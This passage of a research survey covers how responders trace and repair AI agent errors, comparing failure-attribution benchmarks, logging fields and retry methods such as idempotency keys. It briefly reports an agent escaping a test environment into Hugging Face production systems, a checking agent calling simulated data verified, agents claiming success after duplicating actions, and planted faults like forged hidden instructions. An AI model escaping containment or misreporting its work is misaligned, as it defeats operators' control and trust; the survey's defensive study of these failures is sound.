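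Shah and Kathrotia want a rollback record to include, among other items, the outside effects that had already become final. These matter most at this point because the responder still has to repair them.

### The order of recovery work

These dependencies suggest an order for the work:

1. Stop the agent, along with any scheduled jobs and other agents that are using its wrong data. Otherwise the affected set keeps growing while people try to measure it.
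2. Preserve the records, including the damaged data. Rolling an agent back can cut off the part of its session history that contains the mistake, and restoring a database over the damaged one erases the values the agent wrote. Shah and Kathrotia keep the audit log in a separate store partly for this reason.
3. Trace the effects before repairing them. A responder who corrects a supplier's currency first may overlook the payments that used the wrong one, or refund a payment that another team has already cancelled.
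4. Repair the source of the mistake, then its effects. If an agent's note still contains the wrong currency, the agent may put it back into the corrected record.
5. Check the result against the live systems, because a compensation's log entry can be as wrong as any other.

A deadline can justify undoing an action before the trace is finished. If a scheduled payment leaves the bank at five o'clock, someone should cancel it at four. The same applies to restoring a deleted volume near the end of its 48-hour recovery window. In both cases the responder can save the relevant records first, which takes minutes.

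In the repair step, undoing and recalculating follow opposite orders. The responder usually cancels a chain of bookings starting with the last one. To correct the three spending reports in the supplier example, however, the company has to correct the supplier records first, then the payments, and then rerun the reports. If it reran them earlier, they would still be wrong.

The final check should use the system where the action took effect. For the 12 payments, that means checking the bank's statement and confirming with the suppliers that they received the right amount. For the 40 records, it means querying the supplier database, including fields and accounts that nobody expected the agent to change, such as the leftover administrator account in the tests by Kaya and colleagues.

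## Do the records let an investigator find the fault?

A responder has to find the source of a mistake before repairing it. Researchers test whether a record makes this possible by giving a person or a model the record of a failed run, asking which step or component caused the failure, and comparing the answer with the labeled cause.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a team of agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. At step 12, one agent retrieved a ranking. At step 16, another compared the two rankings and missed *Demon Slayer*, although the retrieved ranking contained it. At step 19, the team answered five instead of six. The fault is at step 16, because the retrieval was correct and the final answer only repeated the error.

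This run comes from Who&When, the 2025 collection of 184 labelled failures mentioned earlier. According to *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025), three experts examined the logs and agreed, over several rounds, on the agent at fault and the decisive step. At first, the best of three methods named exactly that step in only 14.2% of runs, a measure called step accuracy. Shah and Kathrotia still cite this figure as a sign that ordinary traces support diagnosis poorly, but newer methods do much better on the same logs, so part of the problem was how the models read them.

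### Results on short and long runs

Deng and colleagues raised step accuracy on Who&When to 52.7%. Their method, DeFA, uses a language model to map which steps relied on which earlier ones. The model then looks for steps that may have broken the task's requirements, traces where each error came from and where it spread, and picks the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

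In November, *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reached 46.7% with a method that it did not compare with DeFA. The method works backwards from the final result, following handovers and repeated text, and shows the model only the linked steps in detail. It used about 7,100 tokens per run, compared with 8,200 to 141,200 for the ten other methods tested. Replacing the model, GLM-5.3-Flash, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 made almost no difference (46.2%).

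Exact accuracy somewhat overstates the progress. When the model that produced DeFA's best score simply read the whole log once, it identified the exact step in 17.9% of runs and came within three steps in 68.5%. DeFA came within three steps in 71.7%, so a person who reads the neighbouring steps anyway would benefit less than the exact scores imply. But coming within three steps is easy in Who&When, because about two-thirds of its runs come from a group that averages only nine steps.

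Faults are much harder to find in longer runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs from coding, travel planning, web and other tasks. The labelled error came a median of 48 steps before the end of the run. In one run, an agent read a nightly room price as the price for two nights. Later checks corrected a different mistake in the budget but not this one.

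| Benchmark | Errors | Average steps per run | Exact step found | Responsible agent found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Natural | 22 | 52.7% | 72.3% |
| Who&When Pro, sample of 300 runs | Planted | 7.5 in the full benchmark | 80.3% | 85.4% |
| LongRCA Bench | Natural | 156 | 24.1% | 51.1% |

The first two rows give DeFA's results, and the third gives those of a method by Zhang and colleagues. The 51.1% is less impressive than it looks, because always naming the role most often at fault in each source of runs would score 40.3%.

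### How far to trust the labels

Correcting the decisive step should, by definition, turn the failure into a success. But *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) points out that the Who&When annotators identified that step by reading logs and did not test their choice by correcting the step and rerunning the task.

People reading the same log often disagree about where the fault is. Zhang and colleagues had 22 computer science students label the LongRCA runs. Two students labelling the same run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Two experts then reviewed the disagreements, so the final labels should be more reliable than any one student's. A method that matches the final labels 24.1% of the time may still be closer to human performance than it appears.

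*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that real failures often have several defensible causes, so benchmarks that accept only one answer understate how well models perform. During recovery, a responder who stops after finding the first of two independent causes will leave the other in place.

Planting an error avoids the disagreement, because the researchers know where they put it. But planting can leave clues to the error's location. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro. They trained a simple word-counting program that looked at the agent's reasoning in each step separately. It picked the faulty step in 100% of runs on one system and 95.2% on the other. On the first system, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the planted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning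 was right 99.7% of the time.

Models that Xu and Gao trained on those labels scored at least 99.7%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while models without that training lost at most nine. DeFA doesn't train on the labels, so this drop is less of a concern for its 80.3% result than for a commercial diagnosis tool that its supplier has trained on planted errors.

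In another benchmark, a similar word-counting program and GPT-4.1 tied at 50.3% overall. The program found more of the planted errors (65.7%, compared with 48.1% for GPT-4.1) but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 54.5%. A company choosing a tool should therefore ask how well it finds natural errors, preferably in the company's own logs.

### What 95 failed runs contained

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When. For each run, a separate instance of Claude read the whole log and recorded where the error entered, whether anything contradicted it, and how the agents responded.

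Errors entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 37 of the 88 Who&When runs, Claude placed the origin before the step human experts had called decisive, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption. Claude and the experts chose the same step in 40 runs, and Claude chose a later one in 11. A company that keeps only the last part of a long trace would probably lose the origin of most errors like these.

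| What happened in the run | Runs |
|---|---|
| The log contradicted the error before the run failed | 68 of 95 (72%) |
| No agent acted on that evidence | 60 of those 68 (88%) |
| An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem | 29 of 95 |
| The agents responded, usually with a retry or a new plan | 34 of 95 |
| The response removed the faulty state completely | 0 of those 34 |

In 41 of the 60 runs with unused evidence, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged it but continued anyway. One checking agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. When agents made a new plan, they typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. This fits the earlier finding that restoring an agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 runs.

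These findings are encouraging for investigators because the log often already contains the evidence they need. They don't show that an automatic checker could have used that evidence in time. Claude was looking for errors in runs it knew had failed, and the study included no successful runs, where a checker might find just as many apparent contradictions. No person checked a sample of Claude's annotations, though the step Claude identified as the origin of the error was within one step of the human label in 59% of the Who&When runs.

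The study's tasks were mostly question answering and programming in closed test environments, which is the larger gap for enterprise use. In 92 of the 95 runs, no action touched a shared or outside system. The study can help a responder look for where a wrong belief began, but it has almost no evidence on wrong payments, emails or customer records.

### A crash that the labels missed

Wang and colleagues noticed that many runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents led by an "orchestrator", ended after the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator. The orchestrator crashed, and the surrounding script printed a final answer that no agent had written.

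They then searched all 184 Who&When logs for the error message, using a simple text search that did not depend on Claude's judgement. It found the crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%) and in none of the other 126. In 25 of the 26, the script had supplied the final answer. The benchmark lists the orchestrator as the agent at fault in four of those 25 runs and another agent, mostly the web-browsing agent, in the other 21.

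Those labels aren't necessarily wrong, because the browsing agent may have made a real mistake before the crash. But a step is decisive only if correcting it would have saved the run, and correcting this mistake might not have. A diagnosis method that attributes the failure to the browsing agent and ignores the crash also scores well on these runs. At a company, an engineer given the same diagnosis could rewrite the browsing agent's instructions while the harness continued to output made-up answers after every rejected request. Logs therefore need to record provider errors and identify which component produced the final output.

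### Which fields lead back to the cause

Benchmarks such as Who&When test how well a model reads a log. To find out which parts of the log matter, researchers have to keep the run the same and change which parts of the log the model sees.

Zhu and Pu (2026) tested this in *TelemetrySuffBench* with 216 faulty and 96 clean runs of simple workflows for tickets, documents and orders. In each faulty run, one of nine components passed on a reference to the wrong record. Some steps later, another component looked up the reference and updated that record without an error message, and a final check showed that the right record hadn't changed. Five models then tried to find the step where the wrong reference came from.

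With the full record, all five models almost always detected that a run had failed, and they identified the step at fault in 33.8% to 97.2% of faulty runs, depending on the model. Zhu and Pu then cut the record down to fields that fit the general conventions of OpenTelemetry, the tracing standard. The models still detected nearly every failure but identified the step at fault at most 0.5% of the time. In 99% of cases they picked the step that updated the wrong record, which was only a symptom. A responder who relied on that result would correct the record but not the component that chose it.

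Removing just the chosen reference also reduced accuracy to zero for every model. This was almost inevitable because many pairs of runs with different origins looked identical without the reference. More surprisingly, four of the five models did as well or better without tool inputs, outputs and state changes, probably because details of later steps draw attention away from the origin. Luo and colleagues saw a similar effect in LongRCA. When they gave GLM-5.3-Flash the full text of every step, its accuracy fell from 23.6% to 19.3%, and it used 2.3 times as many tokens.

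A longer log isn't necessarily better for diagnosis. A company still needs the tool inputs for the repair, but it can leave them out of the first search for the cause.

Full records help less with natural failures. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 220 failed runs, with records of what each agent received and wrote. When Zhu and Pu gave their five models 218 of these records, the models found the decisive step in 9.6% to 24.3% of them. With the contents blanked out, they found none.

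### The test of transfer records

Shah and Kathrotia's proposal, in which the harness records each move of information between prompt, history, memory and the outside world, has the best diagnostic results of all. They tested it on 120 harmless runs and 120 runs with planted faults, 20 of each of six kinds:

- a hidden instruction with a forged source
- a user's constraint lost in compaction
- a note that gained authority
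- an approval reused after a rollback
- a rollback that left old state on the model server
- a sub-agent that broke limits on its permissions or on the data it could trust

| Record | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs wrongly flagged | Exact faulty step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style trace | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Log of tool calls | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checked without a model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
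| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The OpenTelemetry-style trace raised so many false alarms because permitted actions looked suspicious without a lasting record of approvals. The checks that needed no model missed ten faults. In each, a summary had paraphrased a constraint to the point where it no longer applied.

Removing the links between inputs and outputs from the record halved accuracy in finding the faulty step. Accuracy was 65.0% without the fields for approvals and the model server's state, and 83.3% without the comparisons of text before and after a rewrite.

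OpenTelemetry-style records detected nearly every failure in Zhu and Pu's test but fewer than a quarter here. This is probably because Zhu and Pu's runs ended with a check that reported the failure, while a lost constraint or a reused approval may cause no error. Many mistakes in company systems also cause no error, such as the 40 wrong currencies that a supplier database accepted.

The 98.3% does not predict how well the method would trace real errors, because Shah and Kathrotia designed the records with these faults in mind. They acknowledge that the method still needs testing on live agents in production. The tracing was also done by a program that knew the records' fields. The comparison within the table is more convincing than the top score, especially because Zhu and Pu reached a similar conclusion with different faults and readers. Both tests support spending money on fields that connect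 a decision to its source before spending it on more detail about each action.

### When the record can't settle the question

An investigator also needs to recognize when a record is insufficient, since a confident wrong diagnosis can be worse than none. Zhu and Pu tested whether models could do this, using pairs of runs with different origins but identical visible records. The only correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient, and the instructions allowed the models to say so.

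When the record contained little information, every model avoided naming an origin. When it was detailed but still ambiguous, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named one every time, GPT-5.5 in 87.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4% and Claude Opus 5 in 12.5%. Telling the models to rule out other explanations first reduced the rate to 38.9% for GPT-5.5, 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for Claude Opus 5, but didn't help the other two. With that instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol also wrongly declined to answer 34.0% of answerable cases, up from 24.3%.

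A company can have a log and still be unable to explain a decision. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests whether a record is enough to answer questions about a single decision, including who acted, on whose authority, under which policy, and what data the action touched. Its 64 constructed cases cover eight kinds of record, including signed chains of delegation and logs from tool firewalls. Each kind has one complete case and seven in which something is missing or contradictory, such as the policy, the approval or the identity of the agent.

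The simplest checks test only whether a certain kind of record exists. Solozobov counts an overclaim when a check marks a case as sufficient even though a necessary fact is missing.

| Check | Cases called sufficient | Overclaims |
|---|---|---|
| A trace exists | 56 of 64 | 75% |
| A record in a valid format exists | 56 of 64 | 75% |
| A ledger entry exists | 40 of 64 | 50% |
| Four standard kinds of document all exist | 8 of 64 | 0% |
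| The record passes its own format's full validation | 8 of 64 | 0% |
| Solozobov's scorer, which judges each fact | 8 of 64 | 0% |

Only eight of the cases had sufficient evidence. The scorer identified them correctly, but so did two of the simple checks, so the scorer's advantage must come from identifying which facts are missing. It judged 56.25% of the facts correctly. It did worst on what action the agent had requested or carried out, getting 25% right. It scored 75% on who had acted, the same as a scorer that always answered that the evidence was sufficient.

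The overclaim rates result largely from how Solozobov built the cases. All 64 are synthetic, and a trace survives in seven of the eight conditions but is sufficient in only one, which produces the 75% rate. A different choice of missing facts would have produced a different rate, so a company can't use the figure to estimate how often its own logs fall short. Solozobov designed the benchmark and the method behind the scorer, and fixed rules assigned the labels without human review. He acknowledges these problems and has published the cases so that others can test their own scorers.

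DEMM-Bench still usefully shows how an audit can be reassuring but wrong. A company could run a similar exercise on one real decision by listing the facts it would need after a mistake and asking someone outside the team to find each one in the records.

### From benchmarks to a real incident

In real incidents, the difficulty may be the volume of records. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped through weaknesses in a test environment and gained access to the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators recovered and analysed more than 70,000 messages and files to reconstruct what the agent had done. They had to go through the record repeatedly, and each time they found evidence they had missed before.

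Raj and colleagues tested whether models benefit from the same persistence. They collected 50 failed runs with a median of 286,000 tokens of records, and people labelled the first error that mattered in each. After the model's first diagnosis, the researchers told it three more times to challenge its answer and look for evidence it hadn't read. Claude Opus 4.8's F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and misses, rose from 0.471 to 0.608. Asking it only to reconsider raised the score to 0.479. For GPT-5.5, either instruction raised the score from 0.356 to 0.569.

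On short runs, where the model had already read most of the evidence, the extra turns often led it to replace a right answer with a wrong one. A responder should therefore ask for another search when much of the record is still unread, and be wary of simply asking a model whether it is sure.

Even these long records differ from what a company would have after most agent errors. The researchers provided the whole record of a run in one place, while a company may have to gather it from a mail gateway, a database and a supplier, with entries that don't match. The tests also assumed that the records were true, although the readers in *Hearsay* often failed to notice altered ones. None of the tests measured how much time a better record would save an experienced engineer.

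Whether a diagnosis leads to a repair is also mostly untested. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to correct the steps their method identifies and rerun the tasks to see whether they succeed. Deng and colleagues came closest to such a test when they fed DeFA's diagnoses into a system that writes reusable instructions for agents. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's usual feedback. This is good evidence that a diagnosis can help prevent later mistakes, but not that it helps repair one already made, such as a wrong refund to a customer.

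## How is recovery tested, and what have the tests shown?

In a recovery test, researchers plant a fault, let an agent or a responder deal with it, and judge the result by the state of the affected systems. This only works if the tasks have side effects. Perera and colleagues could not test their compensation tool on one benchmark of tool failures because its tasks only read data, so a failure left nothing to clean up. Several benchmarks from the second half of 2026 count the side effects that agents leave behind.

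### A charge with no receipt

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the lost acknowledgement, a fault in which a system carries out a request but its reply never arrives. In its example, an agent renews a subscription for 1,200. The payment service takes the money, the connection drops, and the agent sees only a timeout. Sending the request again may charge the customer twice, but giving up lets the subscription lapse if the first request never got through.

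The researchers ran every task in pairs with the same starting state and random seed, once without the fault and once with it. An agent that can't renew a subscription under normal conditions will also fail when a reply goes missing, and that failure reveals nothing about recovery. The pairs make it possible to leave such cases out. Let Cᵢ be 1 if the agent succeeds in pair i without the fault, and Fᵢ be 1 if it succeeds with the fault. Both are otherwise 0. Then:

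conditional recovery success = Σ CᵢFᵢ ÷ Σ Cᵢ

If an agent completes eight of ten tasks without the fault and four of those eight with it, its score is 4/8, or 50%. To succeed with the fault, the agent must reach the right final state with no duplicate or missing effects.

The main study tested two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, on 12 workflows in areas such as payments, databases and messaging. Across 2,880 pairs, the agents succeeded 83.54% of the time without faults, but their conditional recovery success was 46.72%. A company that tested its agent only without faults would have missed this weakness.

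### Request keys and a private journal

The agents used one of three recovery methods. The first, plain retry, resends a failed call up to three times. The second attaches an idempotency key to each request so that the receiving system can detect repeats. The third keeps a private journal of the agent's calls.

| Method | Conditional recovery success | Trials with duplicate effects |
|---|---|---|
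| Plain retry | 42.77% | 53.33% |
| Request keys | 53.49% | 45.42% |
| Private journal | 43.89% | 51.67% |

The modest average for keys combines very different results:

| Workflow | What the receiving system does with a repeat | Recovery with plain retry | Recovery with keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription renewal | Recognizes the key | 40% | 100% |
| Wire transfer | Recognizes the key | 65% | 100% |
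| Notifications to several systems | Recognizes the key | 100% | 100% |
| Database restructuring | Rejects a second copy under its own rules | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Service contract renewal | Carries it out again | 0% | 0% |
| Urgent pager alert | Carries it out again | 0% | 0% |

Only three of the twelve receiving systems checked keys. All three reached 100%, although the notification service had already done so with plain retry. In five workflows where the receiving system ignored the key and had no other protection, all 400 trials produced duplicates. Database restructuring also improved, but Sah and colleagues don't credit the keys, because the database's own rules blocked the repeated operation.

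Overall, keys had an advantage of 10.72 percentage points over plain retry (95% confidence interval 0 to 24.23), which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers ran each workflow with 20 seeds, but the sample is still twelve workflows. The results for individual workflows are more useful to a company than the average, because the company can find out which of its own services check keys.

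The private journal's result matters most for audit logs. The journal stored a fingerprint of each call the agent made, but it beat plain retry by only 1.12 points, a difference that could easily be chance. After a lost reply, the journal contained the request but not whether the service had carried it out, so the method resent the request. An audit log written by the agent's harness has the same limitation. An entry such as "renewal requested, timed out" doesn't show whether the charge went through, however much detail it gives about the request.

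The journal was a version of EvoUndo, the researchers' own recovery system, restricted for this test so that it couldn't query the receiving system or undo a change. When the researchers let it query the receiving system in a small scripted simulation of two workflows, it recognized the completed change in all 40 cases.

### Combining a log with a query

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested how a log, keys and queries work together. Xu's full system logs each action before sending it, attaches a key, and after a crash queries the receiving system to check whether the action took effect. Xu then removed parts of the system and compared the system's records with a separate record kept at the receiving end.

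In 100 trials, the system crashed after the receiving end had made the change but before the log showed it as complete. With the query, the system determined the outcome of all 100 actions. Without it, keys still prevented every duplicate, but the system could not determine any of the outcomes. A responder could be in the same position after an outage, confident that no customer had paid twice but unable to say which customers had paid.

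The log was also necessary. When Xu removed it, along with several features that depended on it, successful recoveries fell from all 300 to 200. The log identifies the unfinished actions, and the receiving system's record shows what happened to them.

This protection slowed the system. On Linux, the full version handled 42 actions a second, compared with 319 for a version with no safeguards. The slowdown would rarely matter for one agent, since a model usually takes a second or more to choose an action, but it might matter for a service shared by hundreds of agents. The full version also did not mark an action as complete until it had saved evidence of it. When Xu caused these saves to fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. A company therefore has to decide in advance whether its agents should stop or carry on when logging fails.

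The trials reused 24 constructed cases on one machine at a time, so the perfect scores are less conclusive than their large counts suggest. The trials clearly show that preventing duplicates and finding out what happened are separate problems.

### Why the timing of a fault matters

Sah and colleagues later repeated their main test with two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. Across both models, 79.20% of runs without faults succeeded. Conditional recovery success was 21.48% with plain retry, 21.89% with the journal and 33.20% with keys. The advantage of keys again fell just short of statistical significance. Better models probably couldn't help much because the retry method resends a failed call automatically, whatever the model would have chosen.

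The researchers also moved the fault to different points in four of the workflows, and added a method that checks the receiving system before it resends anything:

| Method | Fault before the change | Fault partway through | Reply lost after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 77.17% | 0% | 43.13% |
| Request keys | 77.42% | 0% | 45.98% |
| Private journal | 76.68% | 0% | 45.57% |
| Check before resending | 76.92% | 25.89% | 75.00% |

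If a fault occurs before the change is made, resending is safe, so the choice of recovery method makes little difference. A fault partway through is the hardest to repair because it leaves the work half done. The checking method recovered every time in one workflow, where it could detect that a new version of a service was running and only had to direct traffic to it. It failed every time in the other three. In one, an interrupted command had left a lock file that blocked the next command, and the method had no way to remove the file. In another, the check could not detect the partly uploaded file. After a fault partway through a change, a responder needs both a record of the partial state and a permitted action that can repair it.

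The results with lost replies somewhat overstate how well the checking method works. In seven of the twelve workflows in the original test, the method could not check whether the change had gone through, so it didn't resend the request. It scored 100% on all seven because, with this fault, the change had always gone through. If the request had never arrived, not resending it would have left the subscription unrenewed.

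In a final experiment, Sah and colleagues made every receiving system check keys. The commercial models' conditional recovery success rose to 97.24%, with no duplicates. Of the 21 remaining failures, 17 were errors from the model provider before the agent had done anything, and four were invalid model outputs later in the task. This is the study's strongest evidence for keys, but a company can add key support only to services it controls and has to ask its suppliers to add it to the rest.

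### What careful models can and can't do

Recent models often check whether an action took effect before resending it, if the harness leaves the decision to them. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) instructed nine models to perform every action exactly once and graded 25,930 runs against a ledger of the effects that occurred. When a reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for two weaker ones.

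But the same six models created duplicates in 56% of runs when the original request was delayed rather than complete. The agent checked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then both requests went through. When the network delivered one request twice, the models created duplicates in 74% of runs. The agent saw an ordinary success message, so it had no reason to check.

Li proves that no amount of checking can fully solve the problem of delayed requests. Suppose a request without a key times out. In one case, it never takes effect, and the agent finishes the task within time T by resending it. In the other, the original request takes effect after a delay δ. Let λ be the time it takes for a change to show up in a check. If δ is greater than T + λ, every check returns the same answer in both cases until the agent resends. The agent therefore resends in the second case too, creating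 a duplicate. Zhao's proof about unlogged emails also relies on identical evidence fitting two different sets of facts.

Waiting helps only if the company knows the longest possible delay. With a delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking got 99% of tasks right. With delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour got 84% right and took an average of 50 minutes per task. Automatically attaching a key to every request got 94% right in a minute and a half.

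An out-of-date record also did more harm than no record. In runs with faults, the strongest models duplicated 28% to 31% of unprotected actions when they could look up the result, but only 13% when they could not. The lookup returned a result that did not yet include the delayed request, and the models relied on it. When they had no lookup, they usually asked a person, who could see what had happened. A responder who searches a dashboard minutes after an error could make the same mistake, so it helps to know how long each system takes to show a change.

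In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. A company that looks for mistakes by searching its agents' reports for problems would therefore miss most duplicates of this kind.

### Repairing damage that has already happened

Tests with lost replies measure whether an agent can get through a fault without causing damage. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 tasks in which the damage is already done. In one, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a public chat channel instead of the accounting team's private one. A good repair involves deleting the message, checking who still has access, posting the file in the right channel and informing the people concerned.

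To guide an agent in making repairs, the researchers had it write ten plans and used a small model, trained on 1,130 human comparisons of such plans, to pick one. People then compared pairs of repairs and chose the better one. Based on their choices, a statistical model estimated that people would prefer the guided agent's repair to the unguided agent's 67% of the time. That is a worthwhile gain, but the comparisons didn't measure how much damage either agent left behind.

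Preferences are also an unreliable standard for enterprise repairs. When two people rated the same pair of plans, their agreement was only 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Raters generally favoured quick, narrowly targeted repairs over thorough ones. A quick repair might delete the message but leave a copy that somebody had already downloaded. The test also assumes that somebody has noticed the harm, which can take days in a company.

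Kaya and colleagues used a stricter measure in their database tests. They compared each database's data, accounts and settings before and after a trial, and ignored the agent's report of what it had done. They counted a loss as permanent only if it remained after a recovery drill, a rehearsal that restores a system using its own backup tools. They also planted known damage in every type of database and confirmed that the comparison detected it. Any company running a drill could do the same, since a comparison that misses planted damage would probably miss real damage too.

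Database engineers set two targets that a drill can test. A recovery point objective limits how much recent data a company may lose, and a recovery time objective limits how long recovery may take. At PocketOS, the first restore was missing three months of data, and recovering the rest took about two days. Ding and colleagues recommend that tests of long-running agents report similar figures, along with the success rate and the cost of recovery. They suggest planting faults in the tests, such as corrupted notes, outdated facts, incomplete writes and retries under an expired permission.

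For mistakes in an agent's memory, *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a more selective repair. The method starts with a note already known to be wrong and traces the claims and actions that may have relied on it. It leaves alone any that have independent support from a trusted source and reruns only the affected steps, which limits unnecessary repairs. Auditors can still see the faulty note, but the agent can no longer retrieve it. The method can't reverse effects outside the agent, and it depends on somebody finding the faulty note first.

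### Do fuller records improve recovery?

*SkillLifeBench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of this. It concerns skills, which are sets of instructions or code that an agent reuses. In one example, a company installs a corrected version of a skill that packages files for publication. The company's records list the new version as active, but the agent still has a link to the old code, which adds private files to the package.

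The researchers gave a model the records of such a fault and asked it to choose one of six repairs. They then ran another task to see whether the agent produced useful work without causing the same harm. In some trials, the model received only logs and metadata, such as calls, results, version numbers and approvals. In others, it also received execution records, which identify the code that each call ran. The fault, the model, the available repairs and the time limit stayed the same.

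| Records or method | Faulty systems repaired | Healthy systems that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and metadata | 76 of 154 | 120 of 154 |
| Logs, metadata and execution records | 101 of 154 | 115 of 154 |
| Fixed rule using execution records, no model | 100 of 154 | 120 of 154 |
| Restore everything, no diagnosis | 107 of 154 | 117 of 154 |

The additional records raised the success rate from 49% to 66%. Most of the gain came from fingerprints of the code that ran and from the links between the agent and that code. Removing the fingerprints cut the number of repairs from 101 to 85, and removing the links instead cut it to 91.

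Restoring everything repaired slightly more systems than diagnosis did, without using the records to find the fault. It took longer, averaging 127.5 seconds compared with 97.5, and it intervened in every system, including the healthy ones. The comparison also favours restoration because an approved copy can replace faulty code, which isn't possible with a payment. The test measured whether the fault would cause harm again, so an agent could succeed even if private files it had already published stayed public. Both models were small (Qwen3.5-4B and 9B), and stronger ones might make better use of the basic logs.

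Other tests vary the records but don't measure repair. Zhu and Pu tested whether models could find the origin of a fault. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) reports that diagnosis succeeded in 0% of cases without logs of inputs and outputs, 37.41% with partial logs and 78.57% with complete logs. Those results are synthetic, so they are weak evidence of how much logs would help a real investigator.

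*APTInvestBench* (2026) has investigators reconstruct the same cyberattack from different sets of logs. For each step they fail to support, it identifies whether the evidence was missing from the logs, never retrieved, or retrieved but not cited in their report. The distinction is useful because better logging fixes only the first problem.

### A proposed test of the records

None of these studies measures how responders repair the same agent error when given different combinations of logs, grants, citations and independent records. The test proposed below would do this, but it has no results yet.

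The researchers would build a simulated company with a supplier database, a payment program, email and several agents. They would plant an error, let other systems act on it for two simulated days, and then give each responder the same complaint from a supplier. All responders could use the live systems and the backups. Only the records would differ:

| Group | Records provided | What the new record might add |
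|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A baseline |
| 2 | The agent's log | The actions the agent reported |
| 3 | The log and grants | Systems that the agent could not have changed directly |
| 4 | The log, grants and citations | The source of the error, and what else relied on it |
| 5 | All of these and an independent record | Actions missing from the agent's log |
| 6 | The independent record alone | Whether a company could manage without the agent's log |

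Group 6 is needed because the other groups receive the records in a fixed order. Without it, the test could measure how much an independent record helps a responder who already has everything else, but not how much it helps on its own.

The researchers would measure four things:

- the recall and precision of the affected set that the responder identifies
- the time to containment, from the complaint until the error stops spreading
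- the remaining damage, meaning affected items that are still wrong at the end
- the new damage, meaning items that the repair itself made wrong

All four are necessary. In the earlier example of the 40 wrong currencies, a responder might restore Sunday's copy of the supplier database. This would correct the currencies and earn a perfect score on a test of the supplier records alone, but it would leave the payments and reports wrong and erase every valid change made since Sunday.

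*Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) offers a partial model for scoring. It awards up to 40 points for identifying every affected asset and up to 20 for the right containment actions. It deducts 20 points in either category for an answer that is mostly wrong or missing, which discourages guessing. A company would also want to weight the items by the harm an error could cause, since a wrong bank account matters more than a wrong phone number.

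To find the true affected set, the researchers could use paired runs, as Sah and colleagues did, repeating the simulation without the planted error. The difference between the two runs would include effects that leave no log entry, such as an invoice that the payment program skipped. If the simulated agents vary from run to run, some differences would arise by chance, so the researchers would need several runs without the error for comparison. They should also log separately when a system accepts a request, makes the change and sends the reply, as *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) does. Otherwise they couldn't tell a lost reply from a lost request.

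The result would depend heavily on which errors are chosen. Citations would look useless if no error came from a document, as would the independent record if every agent log were complete. The set should therefore include outdated sources, overly broad grants, duplicate payments and missing log entries. It should also include a few human mistakes, to test whether the records lead responders to blame the agent unfairly. Wang and colleagues checked published reports of agent incidents and have released 108 replications of 96 of them. These would be a good source of realistic errors, though many would probably need more downstream systems to be useful for testing tracing.

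Testing more errors matters more than repeating the same ones. UndoBench, for example, covered only twelve workflows, and its results have wide uncertainty. A test with 30 errors, six groups and three responders for each combination would need 540 sessions, or 1,080 hours if each took two hours. No responder should see the same error twice. Researchers could run the full design with AI models first, then use experienced engineers for the comparisons where the records seemed to make the most difference.

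A company could run a much smaller version as a drill. It could plant one harmless error in a copy of its systems, give one engineer the agent's log and another the log plus the mail gateway's records and the database's change log, and compare what each finds. Two engineers are too few to measure how much the extra records help, but the drill would quickly reveal a log that nobody can open or a backup that won't restore.
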